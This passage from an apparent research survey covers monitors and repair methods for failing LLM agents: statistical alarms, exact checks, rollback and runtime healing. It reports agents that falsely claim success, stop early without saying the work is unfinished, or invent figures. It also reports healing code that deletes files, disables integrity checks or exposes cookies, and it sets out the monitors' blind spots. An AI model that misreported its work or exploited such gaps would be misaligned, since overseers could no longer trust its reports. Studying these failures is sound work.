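Wink clearly helped with online shopping. On SWE-bench Lite, the benchmark most like the work at Meta, it intervened in only three of the 50 tasks. Ji and colleagues count all three as recovered, so the slightly lower score with Wink probably reflects chance in the other 47. On Mind2Web Replay, it intervened in six of 100 tasks, and poor results on those six account for the whole drop in score.

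These results suggest that Wink's design depends heavily on its observer. They don't show that Wink fails at Meta, where a much more capable model classified the faults. With a larger model in both roles, Wink raised completion on Mind2Web Replay from 55% to 58% but had almost no effect on WebShop.

### Why some agents did not recover

To learn why guidance failed, four members of the team at Meta read a random sample of the runs that the judge had marked as not recovered. They assigned each run to one cause:

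| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored the guidance | 37% |
| The agent ended the task too early | 22% |
| The editor or a tool malfunctioned | 19% |
| The agent faced a difficult conflict between two versions of the code | 11% |
| The agent misjudged its own state | 11% |

Better detection would do little about most of these cases. If a tool is broken, for example, the agent needs a working tool or help from a person, not a reminder. In the largest group, the guidance reached the agent but did not change its behaviour.

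Agents may also follow guidance at first and abandon it later. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, the adviser correctly identified all five parts of a repair at step 14. The agent began the repair but wrongly reversed one of its edits at step 56, then submitted an incomplete fix.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, measured how quickly agents stop following instructions. They used τ-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests under a company's rules. After a failed attempt, the agent received instructions for its next one, such as a tool to avoid or an action it had left out. Across 173 of these retries, 99% of agents were still following every instruction immediately after receiving them. The share fell to 71% by the fifth tool call and below half by the thirteenth. The measure is strict because a single violation counts against an agent for the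 rest of the run.

### AgentTether's limits on when to intervene

AgentTether deals with forgotten guidance by repeating it during the new attempt. It checks the agent after each tool result and each written response. It looks for repeated calls, movement away from the goal, unexpected destructive actions and corrections that the agent has still not made. Three guards then limit the interventions:

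- There must be evidence of a specific problem, and the correction must relate to the current guidance.
- A cooldown keeps interventions apart and prevents the system from repeating the same reminder too often.
- The system chooses the least disruptive response. Once the agent has made all the expected corrections, interventions stop.

Nanda and colleagues describe no comparable limits for Wink, and about half of the runs in their recovery data had more than one intervention.

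The evaluation covered 123 tasks that an agent using Qwen3.7-max had initially failed. With up to three further attempts, AgentTether repaired 69.1% of them. Retrying alone, the resampling control, repaired 43.1%. Guidance given only at the start of each attempt repaired 60.2%, so the live interventions added about nine percentage points.

The guards did not always prevent excessive intervention. Among the banking tasks, live intervention rescued 13 but lost three that guidance at the start would have repaired. The system averaged 11 interventions per rescued task and 29 per lost task. Zhao and colleagues think repeated warnings around a necessary action made the agent change its plan when it should have gone ahead.

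Another difference is that AgentTether begins a repair only after the benchmark has reported a failure, so it had no healthy runs to disrupt. At Meta, Wink gets no signal of whether a run will fail. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested AgentTether on writing code.

### Sentry's stored repair lessons

Wink writes new guidance for each fault and keeps no record of what worked, whereas Sentry stores lessons from successful repairs. If an action has an invalid format, Sentry prompts the agent to correct it. If the agent is looping or its reasoning does not match what it has observed, Sentry retrieves up to five lessons about similar faults and uses them to write the guidance. It then monitors the next ten steps and stores a new lesson only if the agent has recovered.

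The agent sees these lessons only when a matching fault occurs. "Broaden the search" is good advice after several searches return nothing, but it can distract an agent that has already found the right product. When Ji and colleagues kept all the lessons in the agent's context at all times, the average reward on WebShop fell from 0.364 to 0.296.

Sentry scored 37% higher on average than the best competing monitor on each of the four benchmarks. Much of this lead comes from its stored lessons. Without them, its reward on WebShop fell from 0.468 to 0.295, close to Wink's 0.264. Sentry used 54% more tokens than the agent alone, while Wink used 1% more.

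The paired experiment with 200 faults also measured final scores. The run with Sentry's guidance scored higher than the run without it in 74 pairs, lower in 25, and the same in 101.

### AutoSOTA's monitor for stuck research agents

The agents in *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) take a published AI paper, get its code running and then try to improve on its results. Li, Shao and colleagues found that such agents can spend hours on one installation error and lose track of the experiment. A separate monitor reads the agent's messages, tool calls and results as they appear, and estimates which phase the work has reached. This helps it distinguish a slow installation from the fifth failed attempt to install the same package.

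Like Wink, the monitor gives general advice and leaves the details to the agent. It might recommend setting up the software by hand after an automatic method has failed, or abandoning a repair that is unlikely to work. Unlike Wink, it can also end a run that exceeds its time limit or restore an earlier working version of the code. Stopping a research run is easier to justify than stopping an agent in an engineer's editor, because a research run can occupy expensive hardware for hours without anyone watching.

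AutoSOTA improved on the published results of 105 out of 125 papers, in about five hours per paper. The monitor's contribution is unclear because Li and colleagues report no test of the system without it. They chose the 125 papers after trial runs on 745, and excluded papers whose software could not be installed or whose experiments took more than four GPU-hours. These exclusions removed many of the cases where an agent was most likely to get stuck.

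## Statistical alarms, exact checks and rollback in one test system

An unknown share of the recoveries credited to several monitors, including Wink, was luck, because nobody retried the same runs without advice. In August 2026, Dubey published a test system that measures how much of the recovery is luck. It combines a statistical alarm that learns from healthy runs, several exact checks on the agent's work, and a repair that rolls a wrong run back to an earlier point and lets the agent continue. In the runs that Dubey repaired, the agents called simulated tools to look up figures and then reported a total, so a program could compute the right answer and grade every attempt.

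### An alarm that adds up surprise

The alarm reads telemetry, a short list of measurements for each step. The list includes the type of action, the length of the output, any error and a numerical summary of the text's meaning. Training uses only healthy runs, so nobody has to collect examples of failure. At every step, the monitor then does three things:

1. It forecasts the telemetry of the next step. Dubey uses a group of echo state networks, small neural networks whose internal connections are random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the output. These networks keep a trace of earlier steps and can learn how a healthy run normally unfolds.
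2. When the step arrives, it measures how far off the forecast was, relative to the errors that are usual in healthy runs. The result is the surprise, z_t. An ordinary step scores around 0.
3. It adds the surprise to a running total, less a fixed allowance k:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k).

The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a threshold. The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up, and the floor at zero prevents a long calm stretch from hiding a later fault. This is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control.

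For example, take k = 0.5, a threshold of 3 and a run that starts to go wrong at the third step.

| Step | Surprise z | z − k | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

The alarm sounds at the fifth step. No single surprise is above 1.7, so a monitor that checked each step separately against a threshold of 2 would miss the fault.

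If a fault raises the average surprise to m, the total takes about h/(m − k) steps to reach a threshold of h. With m = 1.6, that is 3/1.1, or about three steps. A failing run that ends sooner will usually go undetected, and a fault that keeps the average surprise below k may never set off the alarm.

Dubey's results show both weaknesses. When a run had at most three steps left after the fault began, the networks scored only 0.09 higher than a detector without memory, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With nine or more steps left, they scored 0.40 higher. No monitor that relied on the surprise of individual steps detected slow goal drift, in which the agent gradually moves away from its task. Abrupt changes of goal were much easier to detect, with rates of 66% to 86% in four of five collections of real agent runs.

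The monitor is also fast. It takes about 200 microseconds to score a step and another 674 to produce the telemetry, less than a millisecond in total. An agent could wait for Dubey's alarm at every step without noticeable delay, which removes Meta's main reason for not using a blocking monitor.

### What the alarm caught

Dubey collected 2,823 runs from three agent frameworks, using small open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In many of these runs, Dubey injected a fault, for example by corrupting the text a tool returned or trapping the agent in a loop. Dubey therefore knew exactly when the fault began, which is often unclear in natural failures.

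The detection rate of 71%, with false alarms limited to 5%, and the AUROC of 0.872 (guessing would give 0.5) match the results of a separate simulation, although Dubey links them to these runs in the summary. In the simulation, a program generated the telemetry directly, without a language model. Dubey describes it as a study of how the detector works and bases no claims about real deployments on it.

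The results depend heavily on the type of fault. Across ten datasets, Dubey compared faults that change the agent's behavior with those that change only the content it receives.

| Measurements used | Corrupted content (313 runs) | Unusual behaviour (561 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 27% | 74% |
| Behaviour, plus a separate content alarm | 58% | 79% |
| Behaviour and content with one false-alarm budget | 45% | 73% |

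Using behaviour alone, the monitor caught about 57% of the 874 runs. The content measurements, which include a simple test of whether retrieved text shares relevant words with the request, help a good deal with corrupted content. But a separate alarm can only add warnings, so it probably adds false ones too, and the last row is therefore the fairer comparison.

Dubey also combined the echo state networks with the memoryless detector, which measures how unusual each step is by itself. Out of 1,002 runs with injected faults, the networks caught 645, the simpler detector caught 429, and 300 escaped both. The combination caught about 600, based on the shares Dubey gives for each group, which is fewer than the networks alone. But it never did very badly on any dataset, whereas each of its two parts did. It relied mainly on the simpler detector for the short runs of real agents and on the networks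 for the long simulated runs. For agents that finish in a few steps, the networks' memory may not be worth adding.

### Failures that nobody injected

Injected faults may be easier to detect than natural ones. To test this, Dubey ran 30 tasks without injecting faults, at a temperature of 0.9, which makes the model's word choice fairly random. Eleven runs failed. In seven, the agent stopped early without reporting that the work was unfinished. In three, it made up a count, and in one it mixed retrieved facts with unsupported ones.

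On these runs, the statistical monitors detected only one of the three made-up counts, and their AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.42, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because an agent that gives up early produces few steps and little surprise. Even after Dubey recalibrated the monitor for the higher temperature, it raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. A five-line check of whether the agent had completed the task caught all seven early stops without a false alarm.

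Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate. Dubey planned a second study in advance and required at least ten invented results before drawing conclusions. Only two appeared in 55 runs, so Dubey makes no claim about detecting them.

A similar alarm worked better on longer natural failures. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) monitored an agent that operates a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The agent attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a standard benchmark, and failed 71. It claimed success at the end of 64 of those failures, so its own reports were of little use as a warning.

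Their monitor uses the same cumulative sum, also with k = 0.5, but adds up six signals at each step, including the number of tokens, unexpected changes on the screen, and phrases such as "going in circles" in the agent's reasoning. To set the threshold, Kumar and colleagues started with strict values and tried looser ones on successful runs, stopping when they could no longer show statistically that false alarms stayed within the budget. This gives 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is within the budget, provided that later runs resemble the ones used for calibration.

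With a budget of 10%, the alarm caught 42% of failures and disturbed 6.6% of successful runs. The median warning came 31 steps before the end. An alarm that only counted tokens caught 34% of failures with the same budget. Much of the signal therefore comes from failing runs being long. The full alarm caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several programs, but none on tasks with documents or the media player, where the agent tended to make a quick mistake and confidently declare success.

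Kumar and colleagues also used the alarm to start repairs. When it sounded, Claude Opus 5 inspected the run and either sent a short correction or ordered a new plan, at most twice per run. They reran 70 of the failed tasks with this system. The alarm sounded in 38, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. They also reran the 46 successful tasks that the alarm had wrongly flagged at its more sensitive setting, and eight of those failed. The net gain was 15 successful tasks, from 290 to 305. But they did not test reruns without interventions or with interventions at random moments, so luck may account for some of the 23 recoveries.

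### Moving an alarm to another model

A statistical alarm is calibrated to one agent's normal behavior, so it can fail when the agent changes. Dubey trained a monitor on runs of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and applied it to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on a matching set of tasks. Its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the poor result came from a baseline that didn't fit Llama, not from Llama failures being especially hard to detect.

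The monitor also fell to chance when it was moved to a smaller model of the same family. The reason is less clear in this case, because recalibration raised the AUROC only to 0.556. But moving the monitor does not always ruin its ranking, since Dubey reports that it scored 0.745 and 0.779, without retraining, on two collections of runs from other research groups.

The alarm threshold may be less reliable than the monitor's ranking after a change of planner. When Kumar and colleagues replaced their agent's planner with a stronger model, the AUROC fell to 0.717, which is still useful, but the false-alarm rate tripled. An operator who kept the old threshold would see many more healthy runs interrupted and might wrongly conclude that the new planner was worse.

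Dubey recommends collecting healthy runs under the exact conditions of use, with the same temperature, tools and response times. The monitor needs only a small number of them, at least 15, but someone has to confirm that they were healthy and repeat this whenever the model or its tools change.

### Exact checks on totals and tool calls

Dubey's second kind of monitor needs no healthy runs at all. It consists of three fixed checks:

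- The totals check recomputes the agent's total from the tool results that the agent received. If the tools returned 120, 80 and 45 and the agent reported 235, the check finds 245 and flags the run.
- The coverage check confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires. An agent that skips one price and adds up the others correctly would pass the totals check but fail this one.
- The contract check tests whether each result has a form that the tool can actually return.

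None of them has access to the hidden data behind the correct answer. The table compares the first two with the statistical monitor. The new tasks are 120 runs that Dubey collected after fixing the checks.

| Test | Caught by totals check | With coverage check | False alarms, checks | Caught by monitor | False alarms, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.2 | 60% | 96% | 0 of 63 | 54% | 11 of 63 |
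| Temperature 0.9 | 65% | 96% | 0 of 38 | 40% | 6 of 38 |
| New tasks | 54% | 93% | 0 of 64 | not compared | not compared |

At the lower temperature, the totals check caught only slightly more failures than the statistical monitor, but the monitor wrongly flagged 17% of healthy runs. The new tasks are the best test of the checks, because Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in the first set. The small drop from 96% to 93% suggests that the checks were not merely fitted to those failures. They caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of the eight runs with invented results. They raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs, though that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4.6%.

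Dubey then gave the same 120 new tasks to Llama 3.1 without changing the checks. The checks flagged all 110 failed runs and none of the ten healthy ones. They avoid the statistical monitor's calibration problem because a correct sum is the same for every model. But ten healthy runs are too few to tell us much about false alarms, and an agent that fails 92% of its tasks is not a realistic one to deploy.

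The contract check has the best evidence on false alarms, having raised none in 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of the runs with corrupted content and 44% of those with loops, but no other type of injected fault. It can also warn early, because it examines each result as it arrives. In 215 of the 218 runs it flagged, the warning came within one step of the fault. The totals check has to wait for the agent's answer, so it can keep a wrong result from reaching the user but can't save the computation that produced it.

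Much of the success depends on the coverage check, which needs a list of required tool calls. This list is easy to write for a task such as adding up three prices, but if a user asks an agent to find out why a program is slow, nobody knows in advance which calls the agent will need.

Dubey built another check to catch invented numbers. It requires every amount of money in the agent's text to come from a tool result or from arithmetic on such results. When Dubey provoked agents into inventing figures, the check caught six of 11 cases, and it raised no false alarms on nine healthy runs. It also cannot catch a plausible but wrong price that the tool itself returned.

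### An LLM judge that was less accurate than assumed

An alarm that needs little compute can also decide when to call a judge that needs much more. Dubey first tested this design in the simulation, with a hypothetical LLM judge that caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 2% of healthy cases. Calling the judge only when the alarm indicated a possible failure preserved 83% of the detections it would have made if called at every step, with 8% of the calls.

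Dubey then tested a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts from labelled runs. It caught 55% of failures (95% confidence interval 44% to 65%) and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases (2% to 13%). When the simulation used these rates, the design still needed only 6% of the calls, but the share of detections it preserved fell to 43%.

The judge and the statistical alarm had different strengths. The judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift, and the alarm tends to miss some forms of drift. But the judge caught only 18% of the cases with corrupted content. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and a newer model could do much better. Developers would still need to measure the newer judge's accuracy, because the whole design depends on it.

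### Rolling back 55 wrong runs

The repair experiment used the 120 runs at temperature 0.2, of which 63 were correct and 57 were wrong. The checks had flagged 55 of the wrong ones. For each of the 55, Dubey rebuilt the conversation up to a saved step and let the agent continue with new model calls. Each type of repair started from the same saved step and differed only in what the agent received. Dubey tried each one three times and averaged the results. Dubey graded the runs against a separate answer key, which the repair messages did not draw on.

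| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs recovered | p-value against plain retry | Model calls per recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain retry) | 16% | – | 14.7 |
| An adaptive repair | 21% | 0.61 | 10.6 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 0.17 | 7.2 |
| The finding of the failed check, with values | 36% | 0.019 | 8.1 |
| A general request to check the work again | 36% | 0.035 | 5.8 |
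| The name of the failed check, without values | 45% | 0.0005 | 6.4 |

The plain retry is the control, measuring how many runs recover just from sampling again. It recovered about nine runs, while a message naming the failed check recovered about 25. Roughly 16 of the 25 recoveries are therefore due to the message and nine to luck.

Dubey compared five repairs with the same control, and running five tests raises the chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.01. Naming the failed check is the only repair that meets this stricter threshold. The general request and the message with values may also help, but the evidence for them is weaker.

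The test does not establish that naming the check works better than a general request. The difference between 45% and 36% is about five runs out of 55, and Dubey's p-values are only for comparisons of each repair with a plain retry.

Surprisingly, supplying values did not help more. In 26 of the 55 cases, the message with values contained the correct total, but only about 20 runs recovered, so at least six agents must have received the right answer and still failed. Dubey concludes that the recoveries do not come from giving the agent the answer. Telling the agent to use its calculator was similarly disappointing, although most of the errors were arithmetic.

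Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised task success from 52% to 73%. A plain retry would have raised it to about 60%. The repair used a little over one extra model call per run, and it broke no correct runs because the checks had flagged none of them.

That last advantage would disappear if the statistical monitor triggered the repair. The monitor caught about 31 of the 57 wrong runs, but it cannot identify a failed check, so the agent would receive only a general request. At a recovery rate of 36%, about 11 runs would be recovered. The monitor would also send 11 correct runs back for repair, and each one that the repair broke would offset one recovery. Almost half of the runs in this experiment were wrong before any repair, and the trade-off would be worse for an agent that rarely fails.

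### How much a plain retry achieves elsewhere

Other researchers have run similar controls on quite different tasks. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failed runs in which teams of agents had worked on web tasks. Its monitor checks each step as soon as it finishes. If the monitor flags a step as suspicious, the system suspends the run, replays the recorded results up to that point, and continues with advice that fits the symptom. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) used a model that writes programs for a simulated robot arm to lift and stack cubes. After a failure, the researchers reset the scene and gave the model a short instruction, such as to grasp the object before lifting it. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) tested mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every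 step. The repair prompt included the model's failed proof and the error message.

| Study | Task | Success with plain retry | Success with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey | Reporting totals | 16% (one retry) | 45% (one retry) |
| Luan and colleagues | Web tasks | 6.9% (up to three) | 20.1% (one intervention) |
| Aphale and Singh | Robot programs | 68.3% (up to five) | 85.3% (up to five) |
| Li and Li, Qwen3.6-27B | Lean proofs | 26.9% (four samples) | 24.0% (four samples) |

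A recovery rate means little without such a control, because a repair method that recovered 60% of failed runs would be excellent on the web tasks but worse than doing nothing special on the robot tasks.

Retrying can also ruin runs that were going well. Luan and colleagues repeated each of 54 successful runs three times with the same settings, including a temperature of zero, and more than half of the 162 repeats failed. A monitor that responds to false alarms by restarting the whole task could therefore cause many good runs to fail, even if its advice were harmless.

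*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses an even stricter control than Dubey's plain retry. The benchmark restores a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replaces the agent's action with a better one and lets the agent continue. The control restores the same moment but replays the agent's original action, so only the later steps can change. A repair's score is the success rate with the better action minus the success rate with the original, each averaged over five continuations. Dubey's retry lets the agent choose again at the saved step, so its result depends on chance in both that choice and the later steps.

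The best of 13 models raised the success rate on 62 failed runs by 51 points when it could study the whole run first. Canale and Soulis also asked five models to supervise live runs without knowing whether the runs would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but was the weakest live supervisor, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. Dubey's totals check also acts on a finished answer, and repairs that work at that point may not work as well in the middle of a run.

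### Whether the diagnosis matters

Dubey's result suggests that agents benefit from learning which check failed. Aphale and Singh tested this by giving the model advice meant for a different failure on the same task. The model recovered in 86.1% of cases, compared with 85.3% when the advice matched its own failure. One fixed piece of advice per task also reached 86.1%. The advice worked, apparently as a general reminder of how to do the task rather than as a diagnosis.

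If so, the model could have used it from the start. On 700 new scenes, a prompt with fixed advice raised success on the first attempt from 19.3% to 36.9%, although Aphale and Singh had also changed other wording in the prompt. The wrong reminder can also reduce recovery. One instruction told the robot to grasp objects at the centre, but a task with a nut required grasping the rim. Recovery on that task was 82.5% with the advice and 97.5% without it.

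Dubey did not test whether naming a check that had not failed would help as much. Naming the failed check may simply remind the agent to add carefully and look up every item, as the 36% recovery with a general request suggests. Giving all 120 runs this reminder at the start would also be a useful test, because it would need neither a monitor nor a rollback.

Li and Li also found little benefit from correct error messages when the model did not see its failed proof. Qwen3.6-27B solved 41 of 167 problems with the correct message and 39 or 47 with a message from another problem, depending on how they chose that message.

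Showing the model its own failed proof did the most harm. When it saw only that proof, it solved 18 problems, and 16.6% of its new attempts copied the old one exactly. Adding the correct error message raised the number solved to 40, still no better than the 45 it solved by starting afresh. When Li and Li showed it another theorem's failed proof instead, it solved 42. Similarly, when Aphale and Singh asked their model to edit its failed program, it recovered in only 21.4% of cases.

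Dubey's rollback may have worked partly because it removes the steps after the saved point from the conversation, so the agent does not see its wrong calculation when it tries again. Wink keeps the whole history and adds guidance at the end, which could encourage an agent to repeat its mistake.

### Faults that a retry cannot fix

Retrying doesn't help if the fault lies outside the agent. Dubey injected each of five fault types into five live runs and let the statistical alarms start the repairs. All 21 alarms led to a repair attempt, but retries fixed only goal drift, in four of five runs. When a tool was broken, the agent called it again and received the same broken result.

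For loops and chains of tool errors, the system therefore escalates the problem instead of trying to repair it. This still saves time, since agents caught in a loop stopped after ten steps in all five runs, compared with 30 before Dubey added a limit. The system also escalates results without a retry when they fail the contract check. A fifth type of fault, in which the agent's statements are no longer based on its sources, set off no alarms.

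Dubey's tools were mostly simulated, the models were small, and the tasks involved looking up and combining information more than running code. Exact checks should carry over fairly well to programming, where tests and recomputed results can serve as the checks. Rollback is harder to transfer because restoring a conversation does not restore the files an agent has changed or the memory of a program it has started.

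## Repairing a crashed program in place or rewinding it

A program that stops partway can leave its data, files and outside systems half changed. Suppose an agent's script is correcting 1,000 customer records and emailing each customer, and it stops after 400. The variables in its memory are lost, and its log file may end in the middle of a line. If the agent fixes the script and reruns it from the beginning, 400 customers get a second email. EmbodiedAct largely avoids this problem because the only drawback of rerunning a simulation is usually the time it takes.

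An agent can respond in two main ways. It can keep the stopped program alive and repair its data so that the program continues from record 401, or it can return the files and the conversation to an earlier state and try again.

### How Healer repairs a live program

Programmers write handlers for the errors they expect, such as a missing file, but an error without a handler normally ends the program. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Agentic Runtime Healing*, proposed calling a language model at that moment. Their system, Healer, works as follows:

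1. Line i of a Python program raises an error that no handler catches.
2. Healer collects the source code, the error message, the location of the error and the program state S, which consists of the current values of the variables.
3. A language model uses this information to write a short piece of "healing code".
4. Healer runs the healing code on S, which produces a new state S′.
5. The program continues from line i + 1 with S′. If the healing code itself fails, the program ends with an ordinary error report.

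The healing code replaces the failed line for this run only. The source file does not change, so the same bug can crash the program again in a later run.

Sun and colleagues give an example from SOS, a tool that collects system logs. One line creates a folder with `os.makedirs(cmd_output_path)`. If the folder already exists, Python raises a `FileExistsError`, and the tool crashes and loses the logs. The healing code adds `_tmp` to the path and creates that folder instead. It also updates `cmd_output_path`, so the rest of the program uses the new folder.

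Sun and colleagues tested Healer on 1,185 errors, mostly from short solutions to programming exercises. With GPT-4, about 73% of the programs kept running and about 39% produced the correct result, so almost half of those that kept running gave a wrong answer. Ignoring every error produced the correct result only 4.3% of the time, so the repairs did more than suppress errors. Retrying would not have helped, because these errors recur whenever the same code runs on the same input.

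### HealBench's errors from real software

*Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on larger programs. Its benchmark, HealBench, contains 265 runtime errors from 18 Python repositories. Two data libraries, pandas and numpy, account for 62% of the errors. Each error comes with a test that fails on the faulty version and passes with the developers' own fix. The researchers excluded errors that killed the process, so the results apply only to crashes that leave a live program to repair.

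Before a test starts, the framework wraps the repository's statements in error handlers. When a handler catches an error, the program pauses, and an agent can search a read-only copy of the repository, inspect the live variables and submit healing code. The agent can also decline to make a repair and let the original error through.

In one case, the plotting library matplotlib crashed because a function tried to read a drawing object from a sub-figure, but only the parent figure had one. The agent found this relationship in another file and submitted `fig = fig._parent`, which let the function continue with the parent figure.

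The table shows the results with GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model. "Resumed" means that the operation under test ran to completion.

| Method | Resumed | Passed the test | Estimated model cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healer | 29.4% | 17.0% | $0.20 |
| OpenHands | 29.8% | 21.5% | $0.25 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 36.6% | 24.5% | $0.63 |
| Codex | 38.1% | 28.7% | $0.34 |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did best of the combinations tested, resuming 38.11% of the programs (101) and passing the test in 28.68% (76). Healer can't search the repository, which may partly explain why it did worse. Success also depended heavily on the software. Codex fixed eight of the ten errors in the web-scraping library scrapy, but only nine of the 80 in numpy. One repair was often not enough. The median Codex run recorded four crashes, some of which may have resulted from earlier repairs.

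### Why a resumed program can be wrong

Of the 101 programs that Codex resumed, 25 failed their test. One possible reason is that after a repair, the program continues from the end of the error handler instead of retrying the failed statement. If the handler surrounds a whole loop and the third item causes an error, the program may skip the remaining items unless the healing code processes them.

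Sometimes the correct response is to let the program fail. Tan and colleagues describe a function that requires a pair of values but receives only "1.5". Healing code that returns the number 1.5 keeps the program running but removes the check meant to reject this input.

Passing the test does not prove that a repair is safe either, because a test checks only some of a program's effects. In the web browser qutebrowser, the ad blocker could not read a cached file. The healing code deleted the file and then reported the error. The test passed because it checked the error message but not whether the file still existed. In the image library Pillow, an agent responded to an incomplete image by turning on a global option to accept such images. This also turned off some integrity checks on images loaded later. Other healing code printed the values of browser cookies, which can expose a user's login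 session.

### HealGuard's restricted language and data tracking

Tan and colleagues designed HealGuard to detect side effects like these. First, it requires the agent to write healing code in HealCore, a restricted subset of Python. HealCore forbids running text as code, defining new functions or classes, and importing modules outside a short list. HealGuard checks that the code follows these restrictions before it runs. The restrictions block some dangerous operations, such as starting another program through Python's `subprocess` module, and make the effects of the remaining code easier to analyse.

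HealGuard then tracks the data that the healing code changed, a method called taint analysis. If σ⁻ is the program's state before healing and σ⁺ the state afterwards, the tainted locations are

Δ = {x : σ⁻(x) ≠ σ⁺(x)} ∪ W,

where W contains every location the healing code wrote to, even if the value stayed the same. Any value that the program later computes from tainted data also becomes tainted.

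Developers list the operations they want to protect and the input that matters for each, such as the path of a file to be deleted. For the integrity checks in Pillow, that input is the option that turns them off. A run satisfies the safety policy if no protected operation receives tainted input.

Before the program resumes, HealGuard searches the source code for a route from the tainted data to a protected operation. If it finds one, it rejects the repair and raises the original error. If it can rule out any such route, the program resumes normally. If the analysis is inconclusive, the program resumes under closer monitoring, and HealGuard blocks any protected operation whose input it can't show to be independent of the repair.

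Tan and colleagues report that HealGuard flagged 95 (17.4%) of the 545 runs that passed their tests across four methods and three models. Their detailed results suggest that this is the figure for either of HealGuard's two checks alone. When they applied both checks in sequence, only 378 passing runs remained, so HealGuard flagged 167 (31%).

Many of these flags are probably false alarms. On 265 runs that the researchers labelled by hand, HealGuard caught all 17 unsafe repairs but also flagged 49 of the 248 safe ones, so only about a quarter of its warnings were correct. On 684 artificial cases, half of them unsafe, it caught every unsafe case and blocked 68% of the safe ones. Tan and colleagues accept this trade-off because a wrongly rejected repair only brings back the original crash, whereas an unsafe repair can do permanent damage. This is reasonable for a script that someone can run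 again, but less convincing for their opening example, a server on which one malformed image ended every user's request.

All these figures come from applying the checks to saved runs, so they do not show that HealGuard can stop a harmful operation in time. Rejecting a repair does not undo changes the healing code has already made. Failed repairs and the code that agents use to inspect variables can also leave changes behind. Sun and colleagues recommend keeping a snapshot of the program that can be restored, which would limit this damage.

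### How AgentRewind returns to an earlier state

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does not try to repair the current state. For every model call and tool call, it records the input, the output, any error and the time taken. Each record also identifies the version of the agent's working folder before and after the call. The system stores these versions with Git, a version-control program, in a separate repository outside the folder.

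A checkpoint is the pair d_t = (c_t, s_t), where c_t is the conversation the model received at step t and s_t is the state of the files at that moment. The agent can return only to a model call, since that is where it chooses its next action. A rewind goes through these steps:

1. An evaluator rejects the agent's work and asks it to decide whether to continue or go back.
2. The agent calls a tool named `backtrack_candidates`, which lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints and summarises what happened after each.
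3. It chooses one with a second tool, `backtrack_commit`, and writes a note about what went wrong and what to try instead.
4. The software ends the current process and starts a new one. It restores the conversation and the files, which includes recovering deleted files and removing new ones. It reads earlier results from the log, so no old command runs twice.
5. It adds the agent's notes from all rewinds so far to the restored conversation, and the agent continues from there.

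One task shows how rewinding differs from continuing or starting over. An agent had to repair a library for astronomical image files and then build a catalogue, without changing six deliberately damaged test files. When it ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, the program overwrote the damaged files with valid images. An agent that simply continued could not recreate the original files exactly and met nine of the ten requirements. An agent that started over got the files back but lost its repairs to the library, and it still met only eight requirements after 26 restarts. An agent using AgentRewind returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, which restored the files and kept the repairs. It then met all ten requirements.

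### AgentRewind's success rates

Zhuang and colleagues tested four strategies on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist of about eight requirements. After every failed submission, the agent received a description of the first unmet requirement. A run ended after five consecutive submissions failed on the same requirement. The table gives average success rates over repeated runs.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
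|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start over with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a safety monitor that can block actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind did best with both models, but with the smaller model its lead over starting over could be due to chance (p = 0.10 after correction for multiple tests). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, AgentRewind solved 83.1%, only four tasks more than an agent that continued. An agent that started over solved 70.8%.

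In a stricter comparison, Zhuang and colleagues copied each of 50 stuck runs and resumed it twice, once allowing the agent only to continue and once also allowing it to rewind. Both times, the agent received the same account of the failure and the same request to try something different. It recovered in 30% of cases with rewinding and 8% without, so luck and the extra attempt alone are unlikely to explain the gain.

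Restoring only part of the state can be worse than never rewinding. With GPT-5.4, the success rate was 43.9% when the system restored the conversation but not the files, compared with 62.2% when the agent continued without rewinding. Restoring only the conversation leaves the agent with a history that doesn't match the files. When the system restored both but left out the agent's note, the success rate was 51.2%, perhaps because the agent repeated its mistakes.

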